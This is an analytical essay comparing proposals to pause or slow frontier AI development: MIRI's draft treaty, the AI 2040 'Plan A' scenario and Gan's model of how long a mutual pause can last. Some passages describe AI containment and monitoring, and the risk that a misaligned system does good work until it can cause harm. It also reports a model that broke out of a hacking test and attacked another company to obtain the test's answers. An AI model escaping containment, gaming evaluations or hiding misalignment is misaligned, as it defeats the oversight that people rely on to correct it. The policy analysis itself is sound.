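Developers had already exceeded the ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Nobody can reliably predict how much training would produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues chose a level they consider safe with the algorithms of 2025. People could keep using existing models above the ceiling, partly because many can be downloaded by anyone and no government could recall every copy.

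For a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data center open to inspection. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years for 10²⁴. These times are shorter than those in the earlier table of training runs because they assume a less precise number format, which makes the chips faster.

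The draft gives countries 120 days to register all clusters above this size. But under its own timetable, they would register clusters of 100 chips around day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year, so they would probably miss the deadline for the smallest ones.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Sixteen chips would need two years for the forbidden training run only if algorithms stopped improving. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two thirds a year, the same chips could match that run in 81 days after two years of such progress, and in nine days after four years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

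Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than current methods.

The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to allow under monitoring and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

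Enforcing these rules may be feasible because few people do frontier AI research. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Governments could interview them, track their jobs and place auditors in some organizations. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. But Scher and his co-authors concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach without attracting attention.

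One reader objected to MIRI that superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ operations, or about 27 hours on a single H100, and that no government could practically enforce a limit that low. If so, the limits on training would be almost useless, and the halt would depend on preventing anyone from discovering the method.

### Countries outside the agreement and countries that cheat

Members would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out, and might also ban imports of those countries' AI services. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and MIRI suggests that richer members help poorer ones with the costs. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could take part without signing, as it does with nuclear inspections.

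These incentives would probably work on most countries, because outsiders would find it very hard to rebuild the chip supply chain. They would be weaker against a country that already had many chips. If such a country rushed to build superintelligence and members were not sure they could stop it, MIRI expects that some might abandon the agreement and join the race.

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could call an inspection at a suspected site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. Penalties would begin with closer monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorizes members to carry out cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb AI facilities. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Other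 members would promise not to retaliate.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked afterward if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but the United States or China could refuse, and Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

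A bigger problem is that the council decides by consensus. China could veto an inspection of a suspected secret site on its territory, or a finding that it had cheated, and the United States could do the same. Inspectors would still be at the declared data centers, but the formal process could not force either country to open a hidden one. The other country would have to rely on its own spies and then decide whether to attack. In a crisis between the two, the draft treaty would therefore work much like MAIM, though with red lines agreed in advance.

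### How well the draft answers Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would be unstable because rapid progress could turn a small violation into a decisive advantage. The draft's best answer is to slow progress. A cheater with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the limit within a month, but would get only a model of a size already common in 2025. As long as the research restrictions held, other countries might have years to discover a secret project of this size before it produced anything much stronger.

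The answer is weaker if the cheater starts with a powerful model from before the agreement, because it could run that model on hidden chips to search for better algorithms. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. They warn that once AI can do a large share of AI research, an agreement will also have to control how people use existing models. That 2025 judgment therefore becomes less reliable the longer governments wait to sign.

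An open breakout would be much faster. If a country expelled the inspectors from data centers containing a million H100s and could use all the chips in one training run, it would complete 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days. Limits on the connections between chips would add some delay, since engineers would have to rebuild the network. Scher and his co-authors considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, which might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against this because they want people to go on benefiting from current AI. As a result, only the threat of sanctions or force would deter an open breakout.

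The draft also assumes that governments see nothing to gain from building superintelligence first. According to its preamble, superintelligence would kill everyone, including people in the country that built it. But the halt is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, and if they succeed, governments could again see a gain in being first and be more tempted to cheat. Sharing the research results would reduce the danger of one country solving alignment alone, although both countries might then want to race.

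### The missing political will

Several provisions would be acceptable only to governments that were already very worried. American officials would have to let Chinese inspectors veto training runs in the United States, and Chinese officials would have to give American inspectors the same power in China. Both governments would have to punish their own researchers for forbidden work and promise not to retaliate for a justified attack on their data centers. These provisions address breakout, but they cannot create the political will that Aschenbrenner thought was absent.

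Scher and colleagues agree that this political will does not yet exist, but believe it would if leaders understood the risk of extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that governments often lack the will for a policy until something suddenly changes, and suggests that a near miss or a surge of public support could be such a change. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposal to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. Those alliances suggest that rivals can cooperate once they agree on a threat, but the United States and China have not agreed that superintelligence is one.

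The draft includes a plan for reaching the treaty in stages. The two countries would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs, and later test verification methods together and negotiate limits. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advised against beginning with smaller steps on the grounds that the situation was already out of control.

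The staged plan is more realistic, but it takes time. Scher and his co-authors think their limits would be sufficient if countries adopted them today, but admit that further progress could weaken them. If the early stages took three years and algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 27 times as many, so the parties might have to lower the limit before the agreement began.

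Other countries might not have to wait for the two superpowers. On the forum LessWrong, eva b describes an agreement that middle powers could use to deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. It is meant to complement the parts of MIRI's draft that deal with training, chips and research. Middle powers could put some pressure on the superpowers, but they would have much less force behind their threats.

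### Objections to a long halt

A ban on AI research could also slow alignment research. The LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* raises the possibility that researchers will need more advanced systems to make further progress. A commenter replied that very little effort has gone into theoretical work on alignment, and that governments could end the pause and proceed slowly if researchers got stuck.

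The draft partly addresses this objection because the technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, though either government could veto such an exception. Another option is to build AI systems that do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, since the early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trying to. The objection to the treaty is strongest for anyone who thinks developers can safely control systems somewhat more capable than today's.

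Enforcing a halt would also give governments a great deal of power. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that this would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of researchers and data centers, but expect a race to be worse. They think a private company would probably build superintelligence in a race, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. MIRI also argues that a halt achieved through international cooperation would help prevent permanent authoritarian rule.

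This reply is convincing if the alternative is an unregulated race, but less so if the alternative is milder controls. The Executive Council could amend the agreement without the consent of other members, so two governments would write the rules for everyone. A footnote suggests that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. American courts might object to the ban on publishing research. The draft cites the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons as a precedent, but the US Supreme Court has never decided whether those rules violate the right to free speech. The Court might have decided this in a 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped it.

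Under the halt, the public would lose some of the benefits of better AI. Existing models and specialized tools for medicine or science would remain available, so the losses might be small at first. They would grow if more capable general systems could have cured diseases or made people much richer. Scher and his co-authors accept these losses, along with losses to industry and the end of the American lead, because they consider the risk of extinction worse.

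### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and there would have to be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Countries would need strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A cautious development project would proceed under global monitoring. The second condition resembles the scientific consensus in the October 2025 statement, but the statement also requires public support, which the draft does not.

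These conditions appear in the commentary but not in the treaty text. The agreement has no end date, and the council can change it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in force after the other thought the conditions had been met. Scher and his co-authors say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that could last much longer because nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and leaders could still end it early.

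A long halt might also end badly. Scher and his co-authors recognize that leaders may one day have to choose between keeping an agreement that a secret project could be violating and building superintelligence themselves. Leaders who no longer trusted the inspections would have the same fear of being overtaken that Aschenbrenner described.

*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes spreading the amount of progress made in 2025 over five to ten years. The slowdown would continue until superintelligence arrived, so governments would not have to decide when to end it. A commenter objected that governments would still have to judge whether each further step was safe. The objection is fair, but a slowdown would at least give alignment researchers gradually stronger systems to study.

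## AI 2040: Plan A, a verified slowdown by the United States and China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to keep AI from improving itself at full speed. Companies keep building stronger systems, but gradually and under joint inspection, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation and not a prediction, and describes it as the least bad plan it knows of.

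The group's previous scenario, AI 2027, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It reached millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, told Lawfare that plans for handling AI often turn out to be unworkable once someone thinks through how to carry them out. Plan A applies that test to the group's own proposal. It assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. Every other government follows its own interests and tries to thwart the United States when that benefits it, as the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The exercise can therefore help show whether China might accept the deal and keep to it, but it is weak evidence on whether an American president would offer one.

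### The timetable

Not much changes before the deal. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, and AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. The new president then has five options, which AI 2040 labels by letter.

| Plan | American policy |
|---|---|
| D | Race to superintelligence as fast as possible |
| C | Slow down by a few months but stay ahead of China |
| B | Do the same and also hold China back, through export controls, sabotage or military strikes |
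| A | Agree with China on a verified slowdown |
| S | Agree with China to shut development down |

Plan C is close to Aschenbrenner's proposal to spend part of a lead on safety. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that talks with China fail in the short versions of Plans B, C and D because the United States won't let China check American compliance.

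Under Plan A, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. By 2035 the best systems match top human professionals in almost every field and are much faster and cheaper. Development then pauses at this level until 2040 while AI systems work on alignment. The economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, governments limit growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. A dividend from the proceeds of AI supports the rest.

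The scenario's deal may come too late. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, thinks superintelligence is as likely to arrive before 2030 as after, but Kokotajlo expects it sooner and gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, a year before the deal. The monitoring equipment would also take one to two years to prepare, so engineers would have to start by 2027 or early 2028.

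### Chips and data centers under joint control

Washington and Beijing would begin by ordering the few companies that design and make advanced chips to sell only to licensed customers. The two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centers that both could audit. Inspectors from other countries, such as Singapore and Switzerland, might join the audits. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

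The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country that secretly trained AI on the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The plan runs for 11 years, so the margin is small. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, about 5 percent of the chips might stay missing. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute makes AI research about three times as fast. By that rule, a project with 5 percent of the chips would move about 1.8 times as fast as one with 1.5 percent, and might need six years instead of ten.

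Each country would have two kinds of data center. Those that serve customers would work much as they do today, except that slow connections between chips would make training there extremely inefficient. Companies would do research and train new models in the other kind, which would publish a record of everything that happened there.

Each government would regulate its own companies and watch the other's, without a global regulator. Both governments would try to get most of their progress from more compute and hold back better algorithms, because a hidden project could copy a better algorithm at once but not a hundredfold increase in chips. Larger models may also be safer than models with better algorithms, if the larger models still reason in text that people can read.

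### Publishing the research

Under Plan A, anyone could see a new model's architecture, how its developers trained it and which alignment techniques they used. To show why this would be valuable, Kokotajlo cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a hacking test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. OpenAI released details only gradually. With full transparency, researchers everywhere could have studied the model's training and argued about what had gone wrong.

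Published records would also make rules easier to enforce. A government regulator has a small staff, may lack expertise and can give in to pressure. Rival companies and university researchers could use the records to check its work, and they would notice if it punished one company for something it allowed another to do. They could also look for hidden loyalties in AI models. A chatbot with 100 million users could do real damage if it quietly favored its maker's preferred candidate in an election.

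Publication would help other companies and countries reach the frontier, which Kokotajlo wants. He thinks that even several leading AI companies could become a monopoly if all of them were American, because the U.S. government could nationalize them.

The authors also hoped that publication would slow the search for better algorithms, since a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. Readers who discussed the AI Futures Project's announcement online doubted this, arguing that a company would still profit from being first and that researchers might prefer an employer that lets them publish. One reader reported that Romeo Dean, another author, had accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

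MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, bans publishing dangerous research. A reader of Plan A argued for a similar restriction, because researchers might publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The reader proposed letting only people with security clearances see advanced work, with Chinese officials present in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would then know about any such algorithm and could run it in secret. One of Plan A's authors added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

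Transparency is a strong safeguard against companies that conceal dangerous practices. It does less to restrain a government with hidden chips, because that government's secret project would learn everyone else's methods from what they disclose. Regulators would therefore have to stop a dangerous line of research before it produced anything worth copying.

### Alignment work before and during the pause

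While AI approaches the level of top human experts, safety depends mainly on containing it. Companies would keep their systems in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies would monitor these systems for suspicious behavior, and teams of people and AIs would keep trying to break the security. Researchers would also create misaligned systems to test whether they could escape. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling on AI capabilities has to stay below that level.

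At the same time, researchers would use better training data, redesigned training and tools for examining models' internals to make systems that are honest and cooperative. They would not need a guarantee that this held in every situation. During the pause, these systems would do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years.

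Ideally, today's systems would be replaced with a new kind whose safety could be proved. Around 2040, governments would give fully aligned AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people continued to decide policy. Alexander writes that if those AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, governments should wait.

The riskiest step is moving from containing the AI researchers to trusting their results. A misaligned system could do good work until it had a chance to do harm, and Kokotajlo warns that tests may not reveal the misalignment until it is too late. Scher and colleagues called reliance on AI for alignment research an irresponsible gamble. Plan A improves the odds by giving people years to check the work, but the Hugging Face attack shows that containment can fail even with systems well below the planned capability level. Kokotajlo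 puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan.

### Why the authors prefer scaling to a halt

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the plan believe people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it forever. Alexander worries most that a long halt would end before anyone had made good use of it. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A long halt also gives hidden projects more time, while better chips and algorithms make them harder to find. He adds that AI might prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so waiting has its own risks.

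One reader suggested destroying advanced chip factories and many existing chips to make a halt last. If the agreement then collapsed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again. One author replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world that had given up its other chips, whereas under Plan A it would fall behind the legal projects. The reader thought that spies would probably find the hidden project, and that its chips would wear out after about five years with no replacements.

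The preference for Plan A over a complete halt is not very firm. In the same discussion, one author called a complete halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The choice depends largely on whether solving alignment requires more capable AI than today's.

### What happens if the deal collapses

Plan A stops the intelligence explosion while the world keeps building data centers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this a buildup of "dry tinder", because a race that restarted later would go much faster. In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would last if it started later, assuming it would have taken a year in 2030. The third column uses Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, and the fourth uses Davidson's figure of a fivefold speedup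 for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Threefold speedup | Fivefold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 41 days | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 4.5 days | 14 hours |

The shortest times are probably too short, because some experiments take days no matter how many chips a lab has. But even 41 days would give the other country very little time to respond.

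AI 2040: Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The two governments would fit every new data center with a kill switch that either could trigger. In case someone tampered with the switches, the United States could also put its new data centers in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the compute they had added since 2029 and return to roughly where they started. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and says the rest of the plan could work without it, at greater risk. He argues that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centers anyway, and that using a kill switch is less likely to start a world war.

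Davidson doubts that a government would use the switch. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would also deter a government from punishing a cheater. If China destroyed American data centers, it would expect to lose its own, so it might prefer to wait for better evidence. For example, if China valued the loss from an American superintelligence at 100 and the loss of its new data centers at 20, it should act once it is more than 20 percent sure that the United States is cheating. If its economy came to depend on AI and the loss of the data centers rose to 80, it would need to be more than 80 percent sure. The threat would therefore be least believable when an intelligence explosion would be fastest, because data centers would by then pay for most people's incomes.

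A country might also use the switch for reasons other than cheating. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, raises the possibility that China would destroy everyone's compute because its economy relies on compute less than the American economy does. A reckless American president could do the same in an unrelated crisis. The Mongolian and Canadian sites would make either decision easier.

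Davidson leans toward stopping compute growth and letting algorithms improve slowly, which would leave less compute for a later race. But better algorithms are harder to keep from a secret project, and they may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and he is broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

### Why each government would sign

In the scenario, alarming AI incidents convince American leaders that they have lost control of events and that China would overtake them if they slowed down alone. Chinese leaders also fear social disruption and extinction. They are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

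Aschenbrenner expected that any government worried enough to want a treaty would also see how much it could gain by winning. Plan A lowers the expected gain. Kokotajlo thinks a developer racing to superintelligence is more likely than not to lose control of it. By the payoffs in the earlier example, a government that agrees with him should hold back, because its chance of winning and keeping control is below 50 percent. Inspections and kill switches make cheating even less attractive. But Kokotajlo acknowledges that others put the danger at only 10 percent. A president who agreed with them and expected to beat China would still do better by racing, so the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about how hard alignment is.

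The United States has the harder decision, because it would give up a lead. Kokotajlo compares this to nuclear nonproliferation, in which the leading power also accepted some restraint to get a deal. He thinks Americans have an additional reason to accept restraint with AI, because a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which would be harder with nuclear weapons. He expects the cooperation to resemble that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project.

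China's motive for signing is also uncertain. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and may not feel threatened by an American lead of about eight months in AI. One of the authors conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but answered that the United States would have more reason to sign if China were catching up. The deal therefore looks most likely if China believes it is losing and the United States is afraid of its own AI.

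### Who would gain power

China would gain a lot from the deal. Davidson notes that in the scenario the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent, compared with 80 and 8 percent before the deal. Destroying the new data centers would restore the old ten-to-one ratio, but China would keep the published algorithms. Davidson fears that if the deal collapsed and China won, the result could be a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship. Kokotajlo considers spreading power among countries one of the plan's purposes, and he thinks countries such as India have as much reason as China to fear an American monopoly.

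The plan also leaves open how the two governments would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that its AI can learn new skills on the job. American regulators want to ban the method because a model could then change after passing its safety tests, while Chinese regulators consider it safe. The president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by force, and that neither would hand its rival a kill switch without knowing what would happen first. One of the plan's authors replied that muddling through with transparency would still be better than the present, and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

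Perhaps few disputes would reach a president. One reader of the announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI subtly smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle, and companies in Europe and the United States copy the method before it responds. The reader doubted that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and was more confident that governments could control physical objects such as chips and factories.

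The same monitoring could let governments see nearly everything people do with AI. Kokotajlo says customers would keep the privacy they have today. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan allows only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve customers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their data, and up to 100 billion with no such guarantee. The plan also bans more advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid the monitored data centers by running the best AI themselves. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with far more private use and without that ban. The author also argued that Plans B, C and D would be worse for surveillance, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how it worked. The comparison with a race is fair, but nothing in the deal would force either government to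 keep its privacy promises to its own citizens.

### The chances of adoption

After the Hugging Face attack, Kokotajlo raised his estimate that governments would adopt Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent, according to Lawfare. He was also encouraged when about 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for governments to be able to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded favorably. The 80,000 Hours interview gives the authors' range for Plan A or something like it as 5 to 20 percent, so his three-point increase is small compared with the uncertainty.

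A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought "Plan A" neglected an easier choice for a president, which is to take over the AI companies. Voters who distrust those companies might prefer that to a complicated deal with China. Richard Ngo, another critic, worries that by describing a race with China, "Plan A" makes people more likely to believe in one. He would tell policymakers that nobody can win a race in which the winner loses control of its AI. Kokotajlo said Ngo might be right, but the group wanted to start from what people in Washington already believe.

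Kokotajlo's main regret is that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One possible rule would make companies use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research. He expects such rules to slow China too, because Chinese developers largely build on American progress. The president could begin without an agreement with Beijing, but the United States would lose some of its lead if Chinese developers depend on American work less than Kokotajlo thinks.

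## How long a mutual pause can hold: Gan's model

Under the plan in *AI 2040*, the United States and China would stop improving AI for five years while both kept building data centers. Gan examines how long such a pause could last. In his model, a leader and a follower both stop, and each has a limited time to respond if the other secretly starts again. That time gets shorter every month. In his main example, after about a year and a half, the two countries would have to spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to them.

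### Why a follower six months behind needs a year

The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Its speed is

a × e^(γt) × φ + δ × (F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as the follower installs more compute. The factor φ rises as the follower's AI improves, because better AI makes research faster. The second term is diffusion, which each month closes a fixed share δ of the gap between the leader's capability, F, and the follower's, F_B.

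Diffusion therefore slows as the gap closes. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower is covering 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, so it is six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months. By then diffusion supplies only about 6.6 points a month, and near the end almost nothing. The second half takes about eight months, so the follower needs 12 months in all.

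If the follower's own research stays at a constant speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u) / δ, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. In the example, u is 3.9 and δ is 0.133, which gives 12 months.

The 12-month catch-up time in Gan's model comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan works backward from these estimates to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. In his full model, where research accelerates, that share is 81 percent at the start. The simpler formula gives 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead, so the true share is quite uncertain.

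Gan calculates that a leader could lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 by halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at its labs. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, would lengthen it only to 13.3 months.

### The shrinking response window

Gan assumes that both countries' compute doubles every six months during a mutual pause, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Each country's research capacity therefore doubles every year. If the follower starts a secret project two years into the pause, it has four times the research capacity it had when the pause began, and it catches the halted leader in 5.74 months instead of 12. Comparing the two countries' existing models would not reveal this change, because the gap in capability stays the same during the pause.

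The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. Suppose inspectors can discover a secret project within ten months. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has two months left to restart. A year later, the follower needs only 8.61 months, so a discovery at ten months comes too late.

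More monitoring could shorten the time to discovery, but it costs money. To find out when it costs too much, Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. A government that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, but only 1.0 if the other discovers the breakout in time and resumes development. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent.

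Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, because restraint is worth 1.5 more to it than racing. The shorter the window, the more it costs to reach the 32 percent chance of discovery.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
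| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, the two governments could still deter cheating, but they would be better off racing.

### What would lengthen or shorten the pause

Gan varies the inputs one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
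| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The result for cheaper monitoring is a lower bound because Gan's example pause lasts 36 months, and a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before it ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months to afford it, but they have only 12 even at the start.

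Joint safety research helps because it makes restraint more valuable. In Gan's example it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

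The follower in Gan's main example has very weak research of its own, equal to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. China's figure is about 11 percent if the United States has nine times as much compute, as Parrack estimates. That falls between Gan's two closest examples, at about 7 and 18 percent, in which the agreement can last only 8 months and 2.5 months respectively. The main example is therefore probably too optimistic, unless Chinese labs get much less research out of each chip than American labs do.

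### Aschenbrenner's breakout problem in numbers

Aschenbrenner argued that a treaty would be unstable because one side could gain a decisive advantage before the other responded. In Gan's model, he would be right if the catch-up time were shorter than a critical 6.89 months. With the diffusion rate from the 100-point example, a two-month lead gives a catch-up time of about 2.3 months, so no agreement could hold. A lead of roughly four and a half months would be just enough to begin one. That is far less than the two-year lead he wanted, and it is within the range of public estimates of the present gap.

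A larger lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it may also make the follower more eager to cheat. In the main example, Gan assumes that a race would leave each country with half of the resulting power. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would have less to lose by breaking the agreement, and the pause could last only 10.8 months. At 60 percent, it could last only 2.9 months. Gan does not connect these shares to the size of the lead, so we can't tell from the model which effect would be stronger.

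China also has to worry about an American breakout. The main example assumes that China would always have 12 months to respond. If an American breakout instead became decisive after an amount of progress that initially takes 12 months, China's window would also shrink as compute grew, and the agreement could last only until month 12.4.

Gan finds that racing remains an equilibrium even when all the conditions hold, because a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. He also finds that an agreement can last for a time if both governments expect it to, but Aschenbrenner's point that fear alone could destroy a treaty still stands.

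### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

No data supports the payoffs or the cost of monitoring, and Gan presents the dates as illustrations. Some other inputs have little effect. Lengthening the transition from automated engineering to AI that surpasses top scientists from 18 months to 36 moves the limit only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

The cost of monitoring matters much more, since doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan leaves out the security risks of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe, and this omission could determine the result. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

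The monitoring in the example would probably not satisfy a nervous government. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To reduce this to 10 percent, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. That much monitoring would cost each of them about 5.2, while the agreement is worth only 1.5.

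In other respects the model may be too pessimistic. It treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the halted leader. In the main example, the halted leader has AI that automates machine learning engineering, which is far short of superintelligence. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still builds AI that surpasses top human scientists first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is therefore not decisive if all that matters is who builds that AI first.

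A higher risk of catastrophe can make the agreement last longer, but it can also delay the point at which the threat to restart becomes believable. For the payoffs, Gan assumes that governments see a 40 percent risk if both race, but the risk in his simulation of the race is 80 percent. At that level, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race safe enough, and the agreement could then hold until month 10.4. If the simulated risk from racing is only 28 percent, the threat is believable immediately, but the agreement is worth so little that it lasts for only 0.1 months.

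The case for a long pause also depends on what happens afterward. In the simulation, a 24-month pause reduces the risk from 80 percent to 7 percent, but only if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country continues its own program to the end, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent.

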